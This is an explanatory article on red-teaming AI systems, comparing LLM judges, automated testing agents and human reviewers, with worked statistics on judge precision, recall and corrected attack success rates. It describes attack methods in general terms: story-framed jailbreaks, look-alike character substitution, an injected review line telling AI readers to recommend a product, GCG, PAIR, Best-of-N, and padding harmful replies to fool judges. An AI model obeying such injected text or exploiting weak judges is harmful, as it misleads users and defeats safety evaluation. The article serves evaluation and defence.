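# How LLM judges, testing agents and human reviewers complement each other in finding AI vulnerabilities

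## What do LLM judges, testing agents and human reviewers each do?

Red teaming means attacking an AI system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. The system under test is called the target. It may be a plain language model, which takes in text and writes text back, or an agent, which is a language model that can also take actions such as opening web pages, sending email and changing files. A vulnerability is a repeatable way to make the target break a rule it should follow. It has to be repeatable because language models choose their words partly at random. A model can refuse a question once and answer it the next time, so a single bad reply may be a fluke.

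People can do all of this work by hand, and still do much of it. OpenAI employed panels of human testers before it released GPT-4, as Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) note in *Building Safe GenAI Applications*, a survey of the field. But panels are slow and expensive, and language models have taken over parts of the job. A large language model (LLM) judge reads an output and decides whether it is a failure; the term also covers smaller classifiers trained for that one task. A testing agent is an AI system that proposes an attack, observes the target's response and revises the attack, with no human directing each step. A human tester tries to provoke failures and a human reviewer decides whether an output is one, though the same person can do both.

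### One test, four steps

Suppose a shop runs a chat assistant for its customers. The developers trained the underlying model to refuse to write fake product reviews, and the shop wants to know whether a customer could still get the assistant to write them.

The test starts with writing an attack. *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on automated red-teaming services, describes an attack by its objective (the violation the attacker wants to cause), its surface (where the attacker can put text) and its payload (the text itself). Here the objective is a fake review and the surface is the chat box. The payload might be a request for a short story in which a character reads glowing reviews aloud.

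The next step is to run it, which means sending the message and recording what happens. For a chatbot, the record is the reply. A target that can act needs a fuller record, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises testers to log every tool call, every read or write of the agent's memory and every message between agents.

Somebody then has to judge the output, which is hard. Suppose the assistant writes the story, puts one lukewarm review in it, and adds that real reviews should be honest. Whether that counts as a failure depends on a rule that the testers must settle beforehand. The human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of LLM judges, graded replies from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). Everything from 3 up counted as harmful, even if the advice would not have worked. With a stricter definition of harm, fewer of the same replies would have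 counted as failures.

The last step is to confirm the finding by running the attack again to see whether the failure repeats, and by getting a second opinion on the verdict. For *ARES* (2026), a system that finds and repairs safety failures automatically, three people checked 100 randomly chosen outputs that an LLM judge had already labelled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* also recommends turning every successful attack into an automatic test that each later version of the system must pass before release.

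A testing agent mainly writes and runs tests, and an LLM judge evaluates the results. People can do any of this work too, and they do most of the confirming of findings. Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has since handed to the nonprofit Meridian Labs to develop, divides the work this way. A researcher writes a seed instruction, typically a paragraph describing a situation worth testing. In the current version, which Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documents, an auditor model (the testing agent) invents a user from that instruction and talks to the target model for up to 30 turns. A separate judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 kinds of behaviour and writes a justification that cites particular messages. People read the transcripts that look worst. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5.

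The roles aren't always divided this clearly. In AART, a method that Purpura and colleagues describe, a model writes the attacks and people choose which ones are worth running. Still, it makes sense to compare an LLM judge with a human reviewer, and a testing agent with a human tester, because each pair does the same job. Comparing how many vulnerabilities a judge and an agent find makes little sense, because finding a vulnerability requires both an attack and an evaluation of the result.

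### Provoking a failure and recognising it

A test can miss a vulnerability in two quite different ways. Either the attack never sets it off, or the attack does set it off and nobody notices. The chance of detection is therefore a product:

chance of detection = chance of provoking the failure × chance of recognising it once it has happened

If a testing agent provokes a failure in 80% of its campaigns and the judge recognises that failure half the time, together they detect it in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of campaigns. A team can use the same calculation to decide whether to improve the agent or the judge. In this example, a perfect agent would raise detection to only 50%, while a perfect judge would raise it to 80%.

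The recognition figure has to describe the failures that this particular attacker provokes. Some attacks produce garbled or oddly styled text, unlike the plainly harmful text on which developers validate their judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* calls this "attack shift". A new attacker can therefore change both factors at once, and a recognition rate from someone else's benchmark may not apply.

Software engineers have long separated these steps. The PIE framework, as *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) describes it, estimates the probabilities that a program executes a given piece of code, that the code affects the program's data, and that the affected data changes the output. A later model adds that the tester must observe part of the incorrect result. *Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark* (2018) explains that a test can pass even when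 most of the program's final state is wrong, if the test checks only the parts that are correct.

Researchers have measured the gap between these steps for fuzzers, which are programs that look for bugs by feeding software huge quantities of generated input. Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020), in *Magma*, put real, known bugs back into seven open-source programs and attached a small monitor to each bug. The monitor records when an input reaches the faulty code and, separately, when it triggers the fault. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three fuzzers for 24 hours on an updated set of 127 bugs. The fuzzers reached 77 and triggered 43. A fuzzer can also trigger a fault without detecting it, because most fuzzers detect only crashes. A bug that makes a program return a wrong but well-formed answer causes no crash, so detecting it requires a specification or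 a reference to compare the answer against.

Most failures of language models are of that quiet sort. The shop's assistant does not crash when it writes a fake review.

### What evidence each kind of failure leaves

Four kinds of vulnerability differ in how much a reviewer has to see before calling something a failure.

A jailbreak is a user's request worded so that the model gives help its developers trained it to refuse. The request for a short story full of reviews is an example. A single output is enough to show that it worked, because anyone can read the story and check whether it contains a usable fake review.

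A character-level attack changes the spelling, symbols, spacing or encoding of a text in a way that alters the model's behaviour, while a person can still recover the meaning. For example, a customer might ask outright for the fake reviews but replace some letters with look-alike digits. That request is also a jailbreak, so the two kinds of attack can overlap. The reply alone can show that the assistant broke its rule, but to show that the spelling caused the failure, the tester must also send the same request in ordinary letters and get a refusal.

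Misleading context is false, distracting or hostile text in the material that a model reads while doing a task. For example, an AI customer service assistant might look up the returns policy, find an outdated page beside the current one, and tell a customer that she has 14 days to return an item when she has 30. Text that contains instructions meant to divert the model from its user's task is a prompt injection. An example is a line in a product review that tells any AI reading it to recommend the product. The US standards institute NIST, in the taxonomy that the OECD summarises, distinguishes direct from indirect prompt injection, and the line in the review is indirect.

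The evidence for misleading context is a changed answer or a changed action. A polite product recommendation looks fine on its own, so the tester needs to know what the assistant would have recommended without the planted line. To detect a changed action, the tester has to look beyond the conversation. *GreyZone* points out that a reply that appears to comply with an attack does not establish that the action took place, and that effects elsewhere may leave no trace in the reply. If the shop's assistant can issue refunds, for example, the tester needs to check the refund ledger.

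A bias trigger is a detail, such as a name or a dialect, that makes a model treat otherwise equal cases differently. Suppose two customers send the same complaint about a broken kettle under different names, and one gets a refund while the other gets a form to fill in. Neither reply breaks a rule by itself, so the bias shows only when the two are compared. Because replies vary at random, it takes many such pairs to rule out chance. A judge that reads one output at a time cannot find this failure. Red teaming as usually practised may not generate the pairs. Purpura and colleagues sort attacks into four classes, none of which is a paired test: crafted prompts, changes to characters and tokens, attacks that exploit a model's internal gradients, and attacks on the surrounding infrastructure.

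A detection profile lists how often a method finds and misses failures for each kind of vulnerability. It is more useful than a single detection rate, which would average across those kinds.

### Counting successes and mistakes

Say a testing agent sends the shop's assistant 1,000 messages and an LLM judge reads every reply. Careful human reviewers then work out which replies were real failures. With invented numbers, the result might be:

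| | Real failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags the reply | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Judge passes the reply | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall, the "recognising" factor in the product, is the share of real failures that the judge flagged (80 out of 100, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged replies that are real failures (80 out of 125, or 64%). The false positive rate is the share of harmless replies that the judge flagged (45 out of 900, or 5%). The per-attempt attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeeded, which is 12.5% by the judge's count but actually 10%.

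Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general relation between the two figures:

expected reported rate = recall × true rate + false positive rate × (1 − true rate)

With the table's numbers, the reported rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.125. Two models with the same true rate can have different reported rates. In one of the paper's worked examples, two targets both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the outputs from each. The reported rates are 60% and 46% because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on the two targets.

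*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects reported rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision. In the table, this gives 12.5% × 64% = 8%, which is the rate of real failures the judge caught. It is lower than the true rate because the correction removes the 45 false alarms but does not add back the 20 failures the judge missed. Precision also falls as failures become rarer, so false alarms make up a larger share of the flags when the target is safer. If only 10 of the 1,000 replies were real failures, the same judge would flag 8 of them along with about 50 harmless ones, and its precision would drop to roughly 14%.

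Published attack success rates differ in what they count, too. Purpura and colleagues define the rate as successful attacks over total attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues note that published figures usually give the share of attack goals met, and that studies allow different numbers of attempts per goal. If a tester may try 392 times to get a fake review, an attack that works on 1% of tries will succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also gave Llama 2 7B Chat each of 160 prompts from an earlier study 50 times, at a setting that makes its replies more random. They reached a success rate of 83% without a jailbreak. The earlier study, which used a different judge, had reported 31% for one reply per prompt.

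### The judge inside the testing agent

To revise an attack, a testing agent needs feedback on the last attempt, which an LLM judge provides in most designs. Purpura and colleagues describe the common pattern as a loop in which an attacker model writes a prompt, an evaluator model assesses the target's reply, and the attacker revises the prompt based on that assessment.

*The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (2026) describes a program that runs an attack and gets a verdict from a judge. If the verdict is "success", the program stops and returns the attack. Otherwise it collects a critique of the failed attempt from the target's own session, passes it to the attacker for another try, and repeats until the budget runs out. A false positive therefore ends the search with an attack that doesn't work, before a later attempt that might have worked. A false negative makes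 the program abandon an attack that did work. So the judge's errors lower the chance of provoking a failure in the target as well as the chance of recognising one.

Some testing agents carry an LLM judge's errors from one test to the next. The agent in *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) records how often each combination of attacks has succeeded, as scored by an LLM judge, and uses that record to choose its next attack. If the judge wrongly counts a certain style of reply as a success, attacks that produce that style will look effective and the agent will use them more. In *MUZZLE* (2026), which attacks web-browsing agents, the judge rates each attempt as a success, partial success or failure. It also diagnoses why an attempt failed, and a wrong diagnosis misdirects the next attempt.

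The more replies an attack generates, the more likely a judge is to wrongly flag at least one harmless reply. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has about a 98% chance of raising at least one false alarm over 392 harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports an example involving Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 variations of a request and keeps the reply that a judge rates most likely to be harmful. Best-of-N looked like the strongest method in one comparison but was the weakest after the correction for precision. The paper is less clear about another attack, PAIR, which it lists among the methods that don't use judge feedback but also describes as refining prompts with feedback from a safety judge.

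Designers can limit the damage. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged replies for each goal instead of stopping at the first. The judge in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) checks the state of the test environment after each attack, and a different judge explains the failures to the attacker. In the shop example, the first judge would check whether a refund went out. Petri's scoring judge sees only finished transcripts, so it cannot misdirect an ongoing conversation. But the auditor model still has to assess whether the target is resisting, because it responds to resistance by rolling the conversation back and trying another approach. People also use the judge's scores to choose which transcripts to read first, so they may never see a real failure that received a low score.

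## How often does an LLM judge correctly say that an attack succeeded?

Researchers who check LLM judges against human labels report agreement from about 50% to about 98%. Some judges are better than others, but the same judge can score near either end of that range. The result depends heavily on which outputs people labelled and on the labelling rule they followed.

### An audit of hard cases

The lowest figures come from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the audit of March 2026. It used 100 requests drawn at random from the 400 in the test set of HarmBench, a widely used collection of requests that a safe model should refuse. It tested them on four models that anyone can download, ranging from a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters to a Qwen model with 32 billion.

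They attacked each model in five ways. The simplest was to ask directly, many times. GCG appends a string of characters that an algorithm has tuned to make the model start its reply with agreement, and GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's verdicts in the tuning. In PAIR, an attacker model rewords the request. Best-of-N tries variations of the request made by randomly changing characters.

Humans labelled 6,642 of the resulting outputs. The auditors labelled 2,370 themselves and used Labelbox, a data-labelling service, for the other 4,272. Labellers saw the original request and graded the reply on the audit's five-point scale, where 3 and above is harmful. The outside labellers first had to pass a quiz of ten examples. When the auditors reviewed 90 of the outside assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether a reply was harmful. They then compared the human labels with the verdicts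 of four safety judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier.

The comparison by attack and model used 2,746 outputs, half harmful and half harmless within every pairing, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Many of the judges did little better. On direct requests, the HarmBench classifier was right only 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The difficulty of judging responses to direct requests therefore depends on how the particular model writes when it partly complies. Across the four target models, the smaller models' outputs were slightly harder to judge.

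A judge could produce numbers like these if it ranked replies sensibly but used the wrong cut-off. To test for that, the auditors measured how often a judge scores a random harmful reply above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge scored 0.64 for GCG outputs and 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE outputs, which is too poor a ranking for any cut-off to fix.

Accuracy also varied by topic, and even more by individual request. The auditors suggest that subtle propaganda is harder to recognise than explicit violence. When they kept only the 41 requests that judges handled most consistently, average accuracy rose to 70%, from either 57% or 53% (the paper gives both figures). Averaging several judges' scores didn't help much, because the judges tended to fail on the same replies. On some requests, nearly all of them gave the same wrong answer.

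### What the filter left out

People labelled only the outputs that a fifth judge, StrongREJECT, had already scored as harmful. The auditors did this because most attempts fail, and labelling thousands of refusals would have spent the budget on replies that nobody disputes. But since nobody read the replies that StrongREJECT scored as harmless, the audit can't show how many successful attacks it missed. The other four judges were also tested on a much harder set of replies than they would get in ordinary testing.

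The paper almost certainly swaps two percentages when it describes this set. It lists 1,437 harmful outputs (78%) and 5,205 harmless ones (22%), but 1,437 out of 6,642 is 22%. The counts are more likely to be right because the paper also reports that outputs become rarer at each step from score 1 to score 5, which fits a harmless majority. It also calls the split "relatively balanced", which doesn't fit a 78/22 split in either direction. If the counts are right, only about one in five of StrongREJECT's flags in this sample was a real failure.

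*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) can be used to check how much difference it makes to leave out the easy replies, because one of the researchers labelled every reply. The team used GCG to send the 520 requests in AdvBench, another standard set, to two older Llama models. The annotator counted 48 of the 1,040 replies as successful attacks. The team then ran eight automatic evaluators on the same replies: a program that looks for refusal phrases, three classifiers, and GPT-4o with four different judging prompts.

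All eight judges passed the same 918 replies and flagged the same 10. They disagreed on the remaining 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes. Llama Guard 3 made 23 errors, so it agreed with the annotator on 98% of replies. OpenAI's moderation classifier made 80 errors and agreed on 92%, which is lower than the 95% that a judge would have scored by never flagging anything.

The published counts imply that, on the 112 disputed replies, Llama Guard 3 was right at least 80% of the time and OpenAI's classifier only about a third of the time. Selecting hard cases therefore lowers accuracy noticeably for a good judge and much more for a weak one. But it probably doesn't fully explain the audit's result. Llama Guard 3 was also one of the audit's four judges, and there it was tested on more attacks and more varied targets.

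### The same replies under different judges

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a judge's mistakes make the reported success rate too high or too low. Gao (2026) measured precision and recall separately in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, using 596 replies from HarmBench's validation set. Three people had labelled each reply, and Gao treated the majority label as correct. The judges were the HarmBench classifier and three small general-purpose models, each with a short prompt asking whether the reply complied with the harmful request.

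The last column below isn't in the paper but is calculated from its figures. It shows the attack success rate each judge would report for these 596 replies. The rate based on the human labels was about 45%.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, prompted | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompted | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
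| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The trained classifier catches nearly all successful attacks but also flags some failed ones. The prompted models miss many successful attacks, so someone who used Qwen2.5-3B as the judge when testing a chatbot would conclude that the chatbot was almost impossible to break.

Gao then tried to fool the judges by adding harmless text around replies that they had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful part unchanged. For the prompted models, at least one of these additions changed the verdict in 57% to 100% of cases, and a single sentence of refusal at the start was enough in 39% to 88%. The classifier changed its verdict in only 3.4% of cases. But an attacker who could download the classifier and compute which extra characters would lower its score flipped 21 of 30 confident verdicts. Two annotators checked 80 of the flipped replies from these tests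 and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 to be still harmful.

Gao's results do not show that trained classifiers always over-flag or that prompted models always under-flag. Gao tested one classifier, on the dataset that its developers had assembled to validate it, and three small prompted models, without tuning their prompts. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the same HarmBench classifier mostly under-flagged. It missed 21 of the 48 successes, a recall of 56%, and raised only 6 false alarms. The evaluator that came closest to the annotator was a prompted model, GPT-4o, which was given written criteria for harm and answered yes or no.

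The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama 3, and 14 of those 16 were replies to requests for misinformation, such as fake news or fake reviews. OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores a reply without the request, flagged 32 refusals by Llama 3, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. As a result, the HarmBench classifier made Llama 2 look weaker than Llama 3 (4.4% against 1.9%) and the OpenAI classifier made Llama 3 look weaker (7.7% against 3.5%), although the human labels showed hardly any difference between the two models.

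Security teams run into the same problem when they use off-the-shelf tools. Garak is an open-source scanner that sends a model large batches of known attacks and reports a success rate for each category. Most of its built-in evaluators are simple rules, such as a search for refusal phrases. *When Scanners Lie* (Erez, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) ran 25 of Garak's attack categories against three models and used the language model Grok 4.1 as a second evaluator of the same replies. The two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of replies in 22 categories, and on more than half in six.

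To find out which was right, the researchers used a third model, GPT-5.2, as the reference. In the 22 unstable categories, Garak's own evaluators matched its verdicts 72% of the time and Grok 89%. The gap was far larger for requests to write malware, where Garak's evaluator matched 21% of the time and Grok 95%. Garak's evaluators did better in four categories, including leaked training text (88% against 79%), probably because a program can search for an exact passage more reliably than a language model can.

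The reference, GPT-5.2, is itself an LLM judge and can make mistakes. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. If that figure holds for all the replies, the reference's errors could move either score by at most 7 points, which would put Garak's evaluators at 79% at best and Grok at 82% at worst. Grok would still score higher, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

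A single judge can give different success rates depending on the score at which a reply counts as a successful attack. When Wan and colleagues had GPT-4o grade replies from 1 to 5, the success rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 or higher counted and 1.3% if only 5s did. With another prompt, which used a scale from 0 to 10, the rate stayed between 5.6% and 6.2% wherever they set the threshold, because nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 10.

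Some recent papers on jailbreaks report very high success rates. *Into the Gray Zone* (Hung, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 99% across seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Its attack starts with a discussion of real AI safety research and then works the harmful request into it. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, extracts the relevant parts of the conversation and scores them from 0 to 1. A score of 0.8 or more counts as a success, which is a strict cut-off that should exclude hesitant or partial answers.

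But the attack also generates eight rewordings of the request at each attempt and keeps the reply with the highest harm score, which gives the judge many chances to wrongly score a reply as harmful. When the researchers tested whether quoting more of a research paper made the attack stronger, every version scored so close to the top of the scale that they had to have the judge rank the replies against each other. The 99% figure means that the attack almost always gets a reply that DeepSeek-V3.2 rates as full compliance. Whether people would agree depends on how often that judge is wrong about long, academic-sounding answers, which are quite unlike the material in the studies above.

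### How ARES got 96%

*ARES* reports much better results for its judge than the audit found for StrongREJECT, where only about 22% of flags were correct. Three security researchers checked 100 of the *ARES* judge's verdicts and agreed with every "safe" verdict and 96% of the "unsafe" ones. Verdicts from a different judge model, DeepSeek-V3.2, also matched almost all of the original ones.

Both percentages are a judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are actually failures. Precision falls as failures become rarer. A judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies has a precision of 96% if 60% of the replies are failures, but only 15% if 1% are.

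ARES was at the high end of that range. It attacked a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 63.5% of its attempts exposed a weakness, although this includes attempts where only the reward model (the model that scores replies during training) failed. The audit's flags, by contrast, came from attacks that can make thousands of attempts at each request, most of them unsuccessful.

The task was also easier in ARES. Its judge scores replies from 0 to 5, and anything above 0 counts as unsafe, even a vague answer that would help nobody. So the annotators mostly had to separate firm refusals from everything else. In the audit, a reply that seemed to engage with the request but gave only incomplete information could score 2, which counted as harmless. Such replies are hard to classify, but under the ARES rule they would count as unsafe.

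The ARES annotators also worked from the same written policy as the judge. This is a fair test of whether the judge applies the policy correctly, but not of whether the policy is good. In the audit, people used the auditors' scale, while each judge applied its own definition of harm. Llama Guard 3, for instance, assesses whether the text is unsafe, whereas the HarmBench classifier checks for an unambiguous example of what the user requested. Some of the errors the audit counted may therefore be disagreements about the definition of harm. This kind of mismatch is common. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none.

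Several groups have tested the HarmBench classifier on quite different material. *JailbreakBench* (2024) compared six possible judges with labels from three experts. The test set included 100 harmless examples chosen because they look harmful, and the classifier wrongly flagged many of them.

| Study | What people labelled | How often the HarmBench classifier was right |
|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Replies that another judge had flagged, half of them harmful | 45% and 58% (direct requests, two models) |
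| *JailbreakBench* | Replies to jailbreaks, plus 100 harmless lookalikes | 78% |
| Gao | The classifier's own validation set, 45% harmful | 90% |
| Wan and colleagues | Every reply to one attack, 5% harmful | 97% |

The last row shows the best result but is arguably the least informative, because the classifier missed almost half of the successful attacks in that study.

An even split between harmful and harmless examples doesn't by itself bring a judge's score down to 50%. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 models as judges on 534 examples, with roughly equal numbers of each label. (The researchers had to drop OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini because content filters blocked the material to be judged.) GPT-4o and several open models with at least 32 billion parameters agreed closely with the human annotator. But most of the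 examples were answers to plain questions about subjects such as illegal activity or harm to a brand, and only 34 involved jailbreaks. The judges in the audit probably did worse because of attacks that distort a model's writing, combined with a filter that kept only the replies that looked harmful.

A judge's accuracy can depend on who carried out the attack, even when the judge and the rule stay the same. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), GPT-4o caught every reply that people had labelled harmful when the attack was automated, but it missed some when human testers had obtained the replies over several turns of conversation. The researchers used GPT-4o to filter the automated results before human review, where a judge that misses no harmful replies is useful even if it raises false alarms.

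In two smaller validation checks from other papers, all the judges' errors were false alarms. For *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people checked 97 verdicts from Llama Guard 3 and overruled five. In *SynChain* (2026), an LLM judge of agents' actions made four errors on 100 execution logs.

By contrast, the judge in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) missed more violations than it falsely reported, with 26 misses and 10 false alarms in 270 replies. The paper concludes that the judge missed one violation in ten, but this divides the misses by all 270 replies. There were about 194 real violations, so the judge missed about 13% of them. The paper is still right that its attack success rates are probably too low.

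### Correcting a success rate for the judge's mistakes

If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true success rate from the reported one. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 outputs are real failures, and the judge has a recall of 65% and a false positive rate of 10%. It will flag 65 of the 100 failures and 90 of the 900 harmless outputs. That makes 155 flags, so the reported success rate is 15.5% when the true rate is 10%.

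Both Gao and the auditors recommend multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision. Here the precision is 65 out of 155, or about 42%, which gives a corrected rate of 6.5%. This rate doesn't count the 35 failures the judge missed.

To correct for both, take the formula that gives the reported rate from the true rate and solve it for the true rate:

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

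With these numbers, the result is (0.155 − 0.10) / (0.65 − 0.10) = 0.055 / 0.55 = 10%. Dividing the 6.5% by the recall of 65% gives the same answer.

The simpler correction, multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, works well when recall is high. In Gao's data, the HarmBench classifier would report a success rate of 53%, which the correction lowers to 44%, close to the true 45%. But the correction can make an estimate worse. In the data from Wan and colleagues, the same classifier reported 3.2% when the true rate was 4.6%, and the correction lowers the estimate to 2.6%. Gao acknowledges that correcting for precision does not account for low recall.

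The auditors couldn't measure StrongREJECT's recall because nobody had labelled the outputs it passed, so their corrected figures are best read as lower limits. The figures support the claim that false alarms inflated the reported success of Best-of-N, but they can't show how often any of the attacks really worked.

To correct for both kinds of mistake, people must label some of the outputs the judge passed, which is tedious because so few are failures. In the worked example, the judge passes 845 outputs and 35 of them are failures, so a reviewer who reads 100 of them at random will find about four, which is enough for only a very rough estimate of recall.

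Errors in the estimated false positive rate distort the result even more when real failures are rare. If the judge's true false positive rate is 10% but a small validation study estimates it at 12%, the formula gives a success rate of 6.6% instead of 10%. An estimate of 8% gives 13.2%. Estimating the false positive rate to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 900 labelled harmless replies. An error in recall matters less here. Estimating recall at 75% instead of 65% would change the success rate from 10% to 8.5%.

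Error rates taken from another study can also mislead. If a team took the HarmBench classifier's recall of 97% from Gao's study and applied it to replies like those that Wan and colleagues collected, where its recall was 56%, the team would barely correct for the successful attacks that the classifier missed. If a judge does no better than guessing, its recall equals its false positive rate, so the bottom of the fraction is zero and the team can't estimate the true rate from the reported one.

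## How reliable are human reviewers?

Every accuracy figure for an LLM judge depends on human labels, because researchers count the judge as wrong whenever it disagrees with the labels. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect judge will score about 95%. Labeling errors can distort results more when failures are rare. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 replies are real failures, and a reviewer finds all 10 but also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless replies. That adds about 10 false alarms, so about half of the replies labeled as failures are harmless. A perfect judge would flag only the 10 real failures, so its measured recall would be about 50%.

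Researchers usually have no answer key more reliable than the reviewers' own judgments, so they ask two or more people to label the same outputs and measure how often they agree.

### Agreement and chance

Raw agreement is the share of outputs that two reviewers label the same way. It can look high for a bad reason: if almost everything is harmless, two people who flag replies at random will still agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

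kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the level of agreement expected if each reviewer flagged as many replies as they actually did but picked them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 replies. Each flags 50, but they overlap on only 15. They agree on those 15 and on the 915 that neither flagged, so raw agreement is 93%. Chance agreement is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.93 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about 0.26. This low figure is justified, because both reviewers flagged only 15 of the 85 replies that at least one of them flagged.

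Similar raw agreement gives a much higher kappa when about half the replies are harmful than when few are. For *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), the researchers labelled 80 replies themselves and agreed with their LLM judge on 91%. They took chance agreement to be 50%, which gives a kappa of 0.82. In the study by Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation classifier matched the annotator on 92% of replies, but its kappa was 0.21 because so few replies were harmful.

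The same two people can agree well on one question and poorly on another. The raters for *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* agreed 89% of the time on whether a model had complied with a request (kappa 0.80) and 85% of the time on whether its reply was coherent (kappa 0.24). The paper dismisses the second kappa as uninformative because nearly all the replies were coherent. But together with the 85% agreement, it implies that the raters agreed on only about a fifth of the replies that either of them called incoherent, assuming both used that label about equally often.

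The threshold for an acceptable kappa is a matter of convention. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gives 0.60 as a common standard for strong agreement and notes that many texts set the threshold at 0.80.

### How often people agree about harm

People agree almost perfectly on clear-cut replies. Three annotators for *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) labelled 100 replies, about half of them harmful, and reached 0.97 on Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more people. Three annotators for *JailMeter* (2026) reached 0.86 on 100 randomly chosen items from its dataset.

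Borderline replies are much harder to label. For *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two of the researchers labelled 240 replies as safe, harmful or ambiguous, deliberately including many on which automatic judges disagreed. Even after the two researchers had discussed every difference between their labels, only 132 replies had a clear label. The other 45% stayed ambiguous, so they had no right answer to score a judge against.

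Researchers often handle disagreement between reviewers by dropping the disputed cases. *XBreaking* (2025), whose annotators had a kappa of 0.75, tested its judge only on the 105 samples where they had agreed. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also makes the test easier than real use. The judge still got only 80% right.

Disagreement between human reviewers also limits how precisely anyone can compare LLM judges. Two domain experts labelled 700 jailbreak outputs for *GuidedBench* (2025) and agreed with each other on 93%. Each agreed more often with DeepSeek-V3, one on 97% of outputs and the other on 95%. GPT-4o agreed with one expert on 92% and the other on 89%. A gap of three or four points between two judges could therefore come from the choice of expert.

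The labels behind the audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety* look reasonably good by these standards, though the evidence is thin. The auditors' 95% agreement with the outside labellers would give a kappa of about 0.85 if the assignments they checked had the same mix of harmful and harmless replies as the whole dataset. But the auditors checked only 90 assignments, so the true agreement could plausibly be from about 88% to 98%.

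Some studies don't provide enough data to measure agreement between annotators. Wan and colleagues had only one annotator, and they describe the labels as one reference point, not as the truth. In an audit for *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge marked 55% of replies as showing a vulnerability, compared with 30% in the final human labels. The researchers didn't record each annotator's decisions, so nobody can measure how much the annotators agreed before they settled on those labels.

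### Expertise, fatigue and volume

Reviewers can apply a rule correctly only if they can check the facts it depends on. The annotator for Wan and colleagues counted fake news as harmful only if it could plausibly do harm. The researchers point out that someone who knows programming can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about the history of an unfamiliar country. Two doctoral researchers in computer science labelled replies for *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026), and one of them didn't know some of the obscure harmful terms. They labelled ambiguous cases (fewer than 1%) as harmless, which is reasonable but lowers the measured failure rate.

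Direct comparisons of experts and lay reviewers on the same harmful outputs are hard to find. The nearest evidence is from *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), in which crowdworkers and language models labelled social media posts about US elections. The crowdworkers agreed with each other less than the models did, particularly about satire, and their demographic backgrounds affected the labels they chose. The paper suggests that training would help. The lower agreement doesn't mean the crowdworkers were less accurate than the models, because models can agree on a wrong answer, as the judges in *A Coin Flip for Safety* often did.

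The evidence on fatigue is also indirect and does not show how many more failures reviewers miss as they tire. *Power Echoes* (2026), a study of bias in content moderation, cites earlier research in which heavy workloads impaired moderators' attention and judgement. It adds that moderators may concentrate on some kinds of content and become less sensitive to others. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. One said that repeatedly labelling harmful material was mentally exhausting, and most of their companies offered no formal psychological support.

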